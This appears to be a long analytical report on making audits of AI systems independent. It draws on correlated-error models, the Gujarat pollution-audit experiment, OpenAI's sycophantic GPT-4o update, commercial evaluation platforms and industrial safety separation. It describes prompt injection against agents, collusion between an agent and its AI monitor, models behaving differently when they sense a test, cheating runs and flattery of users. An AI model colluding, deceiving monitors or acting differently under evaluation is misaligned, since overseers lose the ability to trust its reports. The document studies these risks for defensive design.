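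To explain where the correlation comes from, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering. With probability γ, a shared component makes every reviewer miss a fault. Otherwise, each reviewer misses it independently with probability q. The chance that a fault gets past k reviewers is then

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves γ unchanged. If reviewers on the same model each miss 10% of faults, and common causes account for 90% of those misses, γ is 9%. Adding more reviewers on that model could not bring the combined miss rate below 9%, but pairing one reviewer with a fully independent auditor that also misses 10% of faults would bring it to 1%.

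Some faults probably do behave like this. A customer's document could contain hidden text that instructs the assistant to approve a claim (prompt injection). Text that deceives one copy of a model is likely to deceive another. METR raised a similar concern about Anthropic's monitoring, that a prompt that triggered misbehavior in a model might also work on the monitors.

However, reviewers can fail together even when they share no components. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of a program that different programmers had written independently from one specification. As Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later theorists explained that some inputs are harder than others, so separate programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

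Two reviewers who have nothing in common can still miss many of the same faults, because some faults are hard for both to find. Suppose 90% of faults are obvious, and each reviewer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are subtle, and each reviewer misses 82% of those. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all faults. Both will miss the same fault 6.8% of the time, rather than the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

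These two explanations lead to different advice about adding reviewers. Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, pointed out that data on pairs of reviewers cannot distinguish between the explanations. The table shows, for each explanation, the chance that a fault gets past every reviewer. Both are fitted to a 10% miss rate and the correlation implied by the nine judges.

| Number of reviewers | A shared component hides some faults from everyone | Faults vary in difficulty |
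|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

In the first case, the insurer would waste its money on a third reviewer. In the second, nine reviewers would miss only a fifth as many faults as two would. The floor Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate is therefore the highest the data allow, and the true floor could be zero. To find out, someone would have to test at least three reviewers on known faults.

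### What the model predicts for an audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their model to an imaginary AI agent that matches a company's orders, invoices and delivery records. They consider four faults: a prompt injection in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor. The chance that an audit uncovers and reports a fault that the agent missed is the product of three factors:

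- the chance that the auditor notices the fault, which depends on the components it shares with the agent
- the chance that the auditor reports what it notices, which depends on who controls it
- 1 if the evidence would show the fault at all, and 0 if not

| Audit | Grades for control, components, evidence | Injection | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
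| Internal team, same model | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different components | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different components | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different components | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros result from the evidence available to the auditor. An auditor with only the provider's ordinary logs cannot tell whether an operator rewrote them, even if the auditor was appointed by a regulator and shares nothing with the agent.

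All of these percentages are assumed or calculated from assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that an internal team would report 60% of what it found and an outside firm 90%. They also assumed that 90% of the misses by an auditor on the same model come from causes it shares with the agent, which leaves the auditor a 9.9% chance of noticing a fault that the agent missed. Multiplying that chance by the internal team's 60% reporting rate gives the 5.9%. Under other assumptions that they consider plausible, the figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation for the internal team includes only its AI auditor and ignores any testing that its human members do themselves.

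The internal team with different components has a catch rate of at least 51.6%, compared with 8.9% on three of the four faults for the outside firm using the agent's own model. This suggests that a company would gain more from changing the auditor's model than from hiring an outside firm, but that conclusion depends on assumptions about correlation that nobody has tested on audits. If common causes accounted for only 46% of the misses of an auditor on the same model, as they seem to for Kohli's judges, the outside firm would catch about 46% of those three faults. If the internal team's different models were also no more diverse than those judges, the team would catch only about 31% of the injections, less than the outside firm. The team is still more likely to catch more, because two copies of one model probably err together more often than judges from seven families do, but its lead could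 be much smaller than the table suggests.

The calculation also ignores false alarms. An auditor that flagged every invoice would miss no faults and score very well in the table, but its findings would be useless to the people reading them. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and ask auditors to publish their false-alarm rates alongside their detection rates.

### Do models favor their own kind?

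An auditor on the same model might also be lenient, which would be a separate problem from sharing blind spots. Anthropic tested for this by asking its models to score records of an AI agent at work, some of which showed the agent doing something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. A smaller Claude model had produced all of the records, but Anthropic sometimes told the grader that they came from Claude and sometimes that they came from another developer's model.

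Opus 4.7 gave scores up to 0.4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, when it believed it was grading Claude. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference. An outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4b*, gives a difference of less than 0.2 points for that model and for Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, showed clearer favoritism.

These small differences suggest that the name on a piece of work has little effect on recent Claude models. But the test doesn't show whether a grader favors work that resembles its own, because another model wrote every record. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an earlier study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, preferred text similar to what it would have written. The test also provides little evidence about shared errors. If the insurer's assistant and its auditor both misunderstand the same exclusion in a policy, even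 an impartial auditor will approve the assistant's reply.

Anthropic also tested for collusion more directly. According to METR, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 monitor another copy of itself in invented scenarios and checked whether it overlooked bad behavior. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much of the grading. METR also objected that models can probably recognize such scenarios as artificial, which makes good behavior in them less informative.

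That objection has since become more serious. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, for which Anthropic again had a model judge the audit transcripts. In 43% of them, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. If a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it, a more independent grader won't solve the problem, because the behavior being graded is unrepresentative.

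METR's work suggests that outside auditors can find things that a developer's tests miss. METR knew of several low-severity kinds of misbehavior in Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. It also counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had checked the two models differently. METR used its own tasks and staff, so these findings don't show whether a different grading model would have made the difference.

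### Does the lowest grade underrate some audits?

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that only the lowest of the three grades should count, because an adversary who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weakness. An auditor under the company's control may approve anything, an auditor on the same model may miss what the system missed, and falsified records can support any conclusion. Averaging the grades would hide the weakness.

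The argument is less convincing for accidental faults, which don't concentrate on an audit's weakest point. The outside judge that Srinivasan and Paragiri added to their wildfire project ran on the same model as the agent it judged, so it would have scored 0 for components. It still rejected a version that made predictions for northern forests much worse. An auditor on the same model can be useful when it has a different task and starts fresh, but it cannot count as independent confirmation.

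An optimizer can select for faults that the auditor cannot see, even if the people running it don't mean to deceive anyone, because it keeps whatever scores well. If the insurer's audit results influence which prompt the optimizer keeps, the insurer should give more attention to the lowest grade than it would for a system that nobody is optimizing.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the lowest-grade rule in their own model by calculating the detection rate for all 64 combinations of grades. The rule rated 23.4% of the combinations too low and 26.6% too high, judged by the fault each audit was worst at catching, while averaging rated 92.2% too high. The lowest-grade rule is clearly better, but it can still mislead a buyer. For example, an internal team with different components and attested records gets a 1 overall, and an audit with a 2 on every scale gets a 2, but in the model the internal team's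 detection rate for the fault it is worst at catching is 51.6%, compared with 45.8% for the other audit.

The rule can also hide an improvement. If a company scores 1 on every scale and then raises its evidence grade to 3, it can detect rewritten logs for the first time, but its overall grade remains 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades and treat the lowest as a summary.

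### Different vendors and weaker auditors

Buying the auditor's model from another vendor reduces shared errors but doesn't remove them. Ghanem and Al-Bander interpret Kohli's results as showing that common causes could account for up to 46% of the judges' misses, even though the judges came from seven model families. In IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial electronics, the expected share for systems of deliberately different design is only about 0.5% to 5%.

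For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander give their highest grade for components only to audits that use more than a second vendor's model. They want ordinary code to perform the most important checks wherever it can, and to read its data through a separate route. A program that compares the assistant's replies with the insurer's policy database would not have a language model's blind spots. It could still be wrong if the database is wrong, or if the programmer misunderstood the policy in the same way as the person who wrote the assistant's instructions.

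Switching the auditor to a different model may also make it worse, because the insurer may already use the best model available, and a cheaper one from another vendor would miss more faults. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how strongly the current assistant's and auditor's errors are correlated. The table below applies the two-reviewer formula to invented figures, again assuming that the assistant misses 10% of faults.

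| Auditor | Faults the auditor misses overall | Correlation with the assistant's misses | Share of the assistant's missed faults that it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, errors nearly identical | 10% | 0.9 | 9% |
| Same model, errors less alike | 10% | 0.44 | 50% |
| Weaker model from another vendor | 40% | 0.2 | 31% |

The weaker auditor misses four times as many faults overall as a copy of the assistant's model, but it is still more than three times as useful if the copy's errors are nearly identical to the assistant's. If the errors are less alike, the copy is the better choice. Researchers who study how to control untrustworthy AI systems sometimes choose a weaker model as a monitor for a different reason: they trust it not to collude with the stronger one.

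The insurer could settle the question for its own assistant without knowing any of these correlations. Its claims staff could collect 200 faulty replies that the assistant failed to correct when asked to check them, mix in 200 sound replies, and give all 400 to each candidate auditor. If the same model caught 20 of the faults and the weaker model caught 60, the weaker model would be the better auditor for this assistant, provided it didn't also flag many more of the sound replies. Using both might be better still, since the same model may catch some faults that the weaker model misses.

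## What happens when people choose or outrank their own checkers?

A company that tests several candidate auditors can pick the most lenient one instead of the most accurate. Human auditors who want to keep a client therefore have a reason to report what the client would like to hear. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

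In 1996, Gujarat's High Court set up a system that required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the system had safeguards. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of any auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

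Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then around $480) for an audit, but the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some of them. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a replacement. The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly moved 233 factories to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

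| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Independent engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

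Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings just inside the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% for the colleges. If the factories had been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the colleges would have found the same cluster.

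Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by 80%, to between 5% and 6% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the factories in the new system. Better auditors moving to the new system therefore cannot explain the improvement.

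About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of it came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which seldom cut off a factory's electricity or threatened closure unless pollution was many times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behavior mainly at factories where the findings were likely to lead to a penalty.

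The size of the fall is less certain than the improvement in honesty. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped these, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Other samples from the same factories suggest the extreme readings were genuine.

### Which part of the reform did the work?

Nobody can tell from the experiment how much each part of the new system contributed, because every factory in it got all the changes at once. Testing each part separately would have required many more factories. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor with higher pay and no checks could keep the extra money. Repeat readings would do little if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

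Reported pollution at the factories in the new system fell during the first year, probably because the factories were cleaning up. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but no group of factories received the other parts of the system without it, so something else could have changed at the same time.

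In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials a say in who audits whom. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules bar auditors from reviewing their own firm's work, but leave fees to later guidelines.

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing random assignment alone. Every Italian town needs a professional auditor to review its budget, and until 2012 the mayor in effect chose that person. The national government then replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw but did not change the rules on auditors' pay. Towns switched as their auditors' terms expired, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare those that switched early with those that switched later. Random assignment raised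 towns' budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. Towns collected over 20% more property tax, apparently by pursuing people who had not been paying, and did not cut spending.

The reform also ended reappointment. Under the old system, 57% of auditors got a second term, which gave those in their first term a reason to please the mayor. The gains were larger in towns where the departing auditor had been in a first term, which suggests that the hope of reappointment was part of the problem. They were also larger where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. According to Vannutelli, the gains also increased with the auditor's expertise, so a town could lose something by replacing a knowledgeable auditor with an impartial one who knows less.

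### Accounting firms that also sold consulting

The evidence from corporate accounting is much less clear. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Lawmakers feared that large consulting fees would make a firm hesitate to challenge a client's accounts.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz tested this fear in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), using fees from 1995 to 2000, before the ban. They compared companies that later had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that did not. Fees for designing financial computer systems and for internal audit work, two of the services at issue, had no statistically significant link with corrections.

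Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* describes a later study of 561 audit offices between 2004 and 2013. As their audit fees fell, the offices concentrated more on selling other services, and their clients' accounts needed more corrections. Even auditors who feared no one may have put their effort into the work that was growing, much as Holmström and Milgrom's employee neglects a task that earns no bonus.

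Defenders of combined services argue that consulting teaches an auditor how a client's business works. An auditor who has helped with a company's taxes may know where its accounts are likely to be wrong, and the Act still allows accounting firms to sell tax services to audit clients for roughly this reason. The argument is plausible because an auditor has to find an error before deciding whether to report it, and consulting could help with the finding. Suppose an auditor with no other work for a client finds 60% of errors and reports 90% of those, which exposes 54% of all errors. If consulting raises the first figure to 75% and lowers the second to 72%, the audit still exposes 54%. A study that counted only exposed errors would show no effect, even though the auditor had become better at finding errors and less willing to report them.

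Corrections to published accounts are also a poor measure of bad auditing, because someone has to discover an error before the company can correct it. A lenient auditor who helps hide an error could even reduce the number of corrections. The Gujarat researchers avoided this problem by measuring the pollution again themselves. The companies in the accounting studies all chose and paid their own auditors, so those studies tested whether extra fees make an existing conflict of interest worse. They are weak evidence that the conflict itself is harmless.

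### Testers who could object but not block

Technology companies have published no experiments like the one in Gujarat, but OpenAI has described in detail how it overruled its own testers. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and released it because users had responded well.

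It finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The good user ratings were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the trial with users included the same kind of rating among its measures. If people tend to approve of flattery, the training would make the model more flattering, which would then raise its ratings in the trial. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The expert testers were one of the few checks that did not depend on such ratings.

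Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. That is easier to say in hindsight, because the testers had worried about tone and style, and none had explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI also did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they object to half of all updates, a rule that any objection blocks a release would stop half of them, probably including many good ones.

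The stronger criticism is that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the tests for deception and invented facts served mainly to track progress. Slingshot AI, by contrast, excluded any prompt that failed its sycophancy measure, however many users the prompt brought back. OpenAI later promised to let behavioral problems block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good.

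### A limit on what enforcement could cost

In the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to an internal document. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. Reuters reported on this and other internal documents in a November 2025 article, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails", and noted that the limit also had to cover honest advertisements that the team blocked by mistake.

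Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit. He also said that the documents gave a selective view, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents don't show whether, or how often, the limit stopped the team from acting.

If Meta did enforce the limit, it was tight. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk. If the team had spent its whole allowance on those advertisements and made no mistakes, it could have removed about 4% of that revenue. A limit of this kind also doesn't grow with the problem, just as a fixed budget for reviewing flagged conversations doesn't.

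Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be a fraud, and the company banned only those rated at least 95% likely. If the only choices are to ban or do nothing, that threshold makes sense when wrongly banning one honest advertiser does as much harm as leaving 19 fraudulent ones alone. But Meta could also charge suspicious advertisers more. Stone said that tests of this policy had reduced scam reports and, slightly, revenue. The extra charges still offset part of the lost revenue, so Meta had a financial interest in where it drew the line between charging and banning.

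A second Reuters report, in December 2025, described a more direct kind of veto. Meta's staff had found a group of accounts, many run by its Chinese advertising partners, that brought in $28 million a month from ads that broke its rules. The enforcement team proposed closing only the worst accounts, which brought in $2.8 million of that, but first wanted to check that the colleagues responsible for advertising growth would not object. Meta said the figures were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

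These two cases show how a company can overrule a check, but they aren't a representative sample, so they don't show how often this happens. OpenAI's update became news because it failed, and Reuters saw only some of Meta's documents.

### Which pressures affect an automated auditor?

Using software as the auditor removes some of the pressures that human auditors face. Before the Italian reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. A program that reads the insurer's transcripts has no career or local ties to influence it. Audit firms in Gujarat reported differently depending on who paid them, but the program won't grade more leniently because the insurer paid for it. But people still choose the program, sell it, read its reports and decide what it may block, so human pressures can still affect the audit.

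| Source of pressure | Among people | With an automated auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Factories and mayors could pick a lenient auditor | A company can try many models and settings and keep the most lenient |
| Payment | The auditor fears losing the client | The program does not, but its vendor does |
| Seniority | OpenAI's managers overruled its testers | Managers can ignore a program's report just as easily |
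| Veto | Meta's enforcement team had a limit on lost revenue | An engineer can write the same limit into the software |

Selection may be a worse problem with software because trying another auditor costs so little, whereas a factory in Gujarat would have had to pay for a new set of visits each time. Suppose the insurer's assistant treats 4% of customers unfairly, and ten accurate audit programs each read a separate random sample of 500 conversations. Their results will differ by chance, and the lowest of the ten will average about 2.7%. If the insurer reports only that one, it reduces its apparent failure rate by a third, even though none of the auditors is biased.

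Random assignment would prevent this if someone outside the optimization team drew the audit program from an approved list and the insurer had to keep the first result. But a draw from a short list of similar models would be less useful than the Italian draw from thousands of accountants. The insurer would no longer control the choice, but the models would still share the errors that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe.

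Payment affects the vendor in ways the insurer may never see. A vendor that wants its customers to renew can set a forgiving default threshold, or test its product mainly on the kinds of fault customers like to hear about. It can also make every customer's audit more lenient with a single software update, whereas in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's first year, a firm that cheated affected only its own clients. A large vendor has more reputation to lose, and Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with a few big auditors can give them better incentives, but they add that American experience suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator.

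An audit program has less power than OpenAI's testers when managers disagree with its result. An employee can argue in a meeting, refuse to sign or resign, but the program only produces a number that people may ignore. However, software can apply a veto very consistently. If the insurer's release program blocks any prompt that fails the audit, no manager has to find the courage to say no each time. The veto works only if nobody with an interest in the release can edit that program or change the pass mark.

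Meta's limit applies directly to an AI deployment, because software was already doing much of the checking there. The insurer could set a similar limit by configuring its monitor to hold back at most 500 replies a month, however many look wrong. The monitor would be as accurate as before, but customers would receive every doubtful reply after the five hundredth.

Repeat checks carry over well because they test the auditor's results, whatever its motives. The insurer could have outside claims handlers reread a random sample of the conversations its audit program had judged. If the program wrongly passed 29% of them, the rate of false reports in Gujarat, ten rereadings would have a 97% chance of exposing at least one mistake. If it wrongly passed only 1%, even 100 rereadings would have a 37% chance of exposing none. The handlers might also disagree about whether a reply was fair, which is less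 of a problem when two laboratories measure the same chimney.

For rare faults, the insurer could use an idea from economic theory that Duflo and colleagues mention, in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. They considered repeat readings a good substitute in Gujarat, where pollution varies by itself. Transcripts are much easier to change than a factory's emissions, so each month someone outside the optimization team could secretly include a few transcripts with known faults in the audit, like those used to compare candidate auditors.

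## What is gained and lost by putting both jobs in one tool?

Every safeguard that relies on an outside party gives the insurer another contract to manage and another queue that can delay findings. A single tool that both audits and improves the assistant would avoid much of this, and several software companies now sell such tools.

### The case for one tool

A combined tool can keep a single record of each conversation, with the customer's message, the assistant's reply, the prompt version, the documents the assistant consulted and the score. With separate tools, someone has to match two sets of records to trace a fault to its cause. If the insurer's auditor stores only the finished replies, it can show that 40 customers received the wrong deadline, but not that all 40 replies came from the prompt that went live on Tuesday.

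A combined tool also gives the optimizer the full failing conversations from the audit, rather than a line in a monthly report. The tool can then draft a fix from those conversations and keep them as tests in case the fault returns.

Computing costs matter little, as Wahi's loop showed, so a combined tool mainly saves on staff time, supplier contracts and the privacy checks needed before giving customers' conversations to an outside firm. A small company that can't afford a separate auditor may have to choose between a combined tool and no audit at all. A tool that has worked on a system for months may also be better at locating that system's faults, much as accounting firms say that consulting teaches them about the companies they audit.

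Speed is probably the greatest advantage, and a simple formula gives an idea of its value. Suppose an audit finds a share d of faults, and the company repairs those r days after they appear. The rest last u days, until complaints reveal them. The average fault then lasts

dr + (1 − d)u

days. Say that missed faults last 180 days. If a separate audit finds 80% of faults and repairs take 30 days, the average fault lasts 60 days. A combined tool that repairs faults in 3 days needs to find only 68% of them to do equally well. If each fault misleads 1% of the insurer's customers, or about 33 people a day, a combined tool that found 75% would spare about 425 people per fault. One that found only 50% would mislead about 1,050 more people per fault than the separate audit.

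The insurer could also keep its auditor separate and speed up the hand-offs. If repairs took 10 days instead of 30, the combined tool would have to find 77% of faults to match the separate audit.

In the formula, a fault counts as repaired when it stops harming customers. A combined tool would record a repair when its own audit stopped finding the fault, even if the assistant was now doing the same harm in a form the audit misses.

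### What current platforms combine

LangChain's *Engine overview* describes Engine, an agent that scans the records of a customer's AI system for recurring failures. It looks for the cause of each failure, reading the source code if the customer allows it, and proposes a fix. It also turns failing cases into test examples and reopens an issue if the failure returns. Engine cannot apply its own code changes, so the customer has to accept each one.

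Engine changes its priorities based on how customers respond to its findings. In LangChain's example, Engine flags a credit card number in a payment system as exposed personal data. The system handles card numbers by design, so the customer marks the finding as incorrect, and Engine records that such numbers are normal there. If the customer keeps dismissing findings of one kind, Engine lowers their severity one level at a time, though never below "low".

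Engine learns to rank findings lower when people keep dismissing similar ones. This reduces useless warnings, but the people dismissing them may belong to the optimization team. If the insurer's team kept dismissing findings about discouraging replies, Engine would rank those findings lower even though nobody had changed a threshold. The customer can read and edit the rules Engine has learned, so an outside reviewer with access to them could notice this.

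Engine's coverage also depends on a budget. By default, once an organization has spent $750 in a month, LangChain pauses new scans until the next month begins or someone raises the limit. If the insurer's traffic doubled, its audit might stop halfway through the month.

Braintrust, which also sells testing software, gives its agent, Loop, wider powers. Loop can investigate logs and edit prompts, graders, and test sets. It cannot delete a whole test set, but it can delete rows from one. Loop asks for approval before it changes anything, unless the user turns on automatic acceptance. Braintrust warns that this setting can allow changes to live systems, such as a new rule for scoring live traffic, although some actions still require approval.

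Loop works within the permissions of the person using it and cannot change anyone's permissions, a restriction that fits Clark and Wilson's rule E4. But an engineer with permission to edit both the prompt and the grader can approve changes to both in one conversation. If the score then rises, the engineer's managers cannot tell from the score alone whether the assistant improved or the grading became easier.

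According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026), the customer has to approve every recommended change before it goes live. The service also saves each configuration as a version that nobody can alter, which helps an auditor reconstruct what was running. However, AWS lets the optimizer reuse scores from the continuous evaluation of live sessions when it writes the next prompt. This avoids grading the sessions again, but the optimizer then targets the same score that the customer uses to monitor the live assistant.

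AWS's live trials of new versions use continuous evaluation too. If the customer chooses the same evaluator throughout, a fault it misses can go undetected in both the prompt rewriting and the trial. AWS points out that customers set the standard, so the insurer could use one evaluator when rewriting prompts and a different one to judge the trial without leaving the platform.

### OpenAI and Promptfoo

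Companies that sell models are also buying the tools that test them. On March 9, 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI systems for security faults and for behavior that breaks a company's policies. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for building and running AI agents, and to make automated security testing a standard part of the platform (OpenAI, 2026).

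Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the software open source and to keep supporting models from many providers. They also reported that teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. In their announcements, neither company promised to keep Promptfoo independent of OpenAI's management, for instance through a separate board or a right to publish results that embarrass OpenAI.

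The promises they did make have some value. Anyone can inspect open-source tests for bias toward OpenAI's models, and customers can keep using an old copy if they dislike a new version. But as the owner, OpenAI would decide which tests Promptfoo's staff write next, and inspecting the existing tests won't show whether they have stopped working on a subject.

In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was closing its testing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Customers who switch can keep their tests in a file alongside their software, whereas Evals kept them on OpenAI's platform. This gives them some control over the tests even if OpenAI supplies both the model and the testing tool.

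### A reported 40% fall in safety incidents

Joshi and Shukla's *Governance- and Security-by-Design*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, makes a more ambitious argument for building oversight into a system. It argues that periodic outside reviews cannot keep up with an AI agent that may make thousands of decisions a minute and change between assessments. It proposes instead putting "governance agents" inside the system, where the agents can read its internal state, block its actions or call for a person.

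They tested the design in three deployments and compared the results with "systems using traditional external monitoring":

| Deployment | Fall in safety incidents | Decisions that needed intervention or review | How much earlier it detected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare diagnostics | 40% | 2.3% | 4.2 days |
| Financial risk assessment | 35% | 1.8% | 5.1 days |
| Legal document analysis | 45% | 3.1% | 4.9 days |

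The average fall is 40%, but Joshi and Shukla give no incident counts, don't define an incident, and don't explain how they chose the systems for comparison. Without the counts, a 40% fall could mean a drop from 500 incidents to 300 or from five to three. If two equally safe systems had eight incidents between them, a split at least as uneven as five to three would occur about 73% of the time. The definition matters because the count can fall when a monitor becomes laxer, as the insurer's did.

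Even an accurate figure of 40% would not show that one tool should do both jobs. Joshi and Shukla describe traditional oversight as periodic and based on samples. Their own design monitors continuously and can block actions, and a separate monitor could do both of these things too. Their governance agents are in fact separate from the agents that do the work. The two groups share a coordinator, which steers the whole system by weighing four objectives:

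μ = αₛ∇S + αₑ∇E + α_f∇F + α_g∇G

S, E, F and G stand for security, efficiency, functionality and governance. Each ∇ term is the direction of change that would most improve one objective, and each α is the weight the coordinator gives that objective. Because the terms are added, a large gain in efficiency can outweigh a loss of security. Other agents in the design restrict these trade-offs by enforcing hard limits regardless of the effect on performance.

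Joshi and Shukla acknowledge that researchers have not sufficiently studied whether a working agent could learn to evade the governance agents. They also want independent auditors to verify the built-in governance of systems that write code or modify themselves. Their paper therefore supports continuous internal checks, with outside audits added for riskier systems.

### Control and protection in plants and reactors

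Chemical engineers faced a similar choice long before AI companies did. A plant's control system adjusts valves and pumps to keep production running well. Its safety system shuts the process down if a measurement crosses a dangerous limit, and otherwise does nothing. IEC 61511, the main international safety standard for such plants, calls for the two to be separate unless the control system also meets the standard's requirements.

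One reason is that a failure of the control system often creates the emergency. If a stuck sensor causes the control system to overfill a tank, and the safety system reads the same sensor, neither will stop the flow. Duplicate sensors don't always help. ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, gives the example of someone miscalibrating a whole bank of redundant instruments.

Suppose the control system fails dangerously once every 10 years, and the safety system fails to respond 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, an accident will happen about once every 1,000 years. If 10% of the control failures also disable the safety system, an accident will happen about once every 92 years.

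Engineers retune a control system to improve production, but they should seldom need to change a safety limit. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* warns that programmers are more likely to change a safety protection by accident when the control and safety systems are integrated. It also lists advantages of integration, including easier simulation of the whole plant, shared spare parts and less training. Separate equipment makes a plant more complicated, and maintaining it can take up time that staff could spend on more serious risks.

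In many plants, the two systems share some equipment. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group concerned with safety systems, describes designs in which engineers program both systems from one workstation, with access protection for the safety code. In a design it calls "common", both programs run on the same controller and software keeps them apart, which the Association notes makes independence harder to demonstrate. Because one contractor often builds both systems, the Association also stresses that engineers should treat them as separate while building them.

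US nuclear rules allow limited sharing too. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's General Design Criterion 24, a reactor's control and protection systems may share a component only if the protection system would still meet all its requirements without that component. Suppose a reactor shuts down when any two of four temperature sensors read too high, and the control system also uses one of the four. If that sensor fails and then another does, the remaining two can still shut the reactor down.

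The requirement also depends on how much harm a failure could do. Under NRC guidance, most reactors that aren't built to generate power, such as research reactors, can pose an acceptably small risk without a separate protection system, but high-power test reactors may need one.

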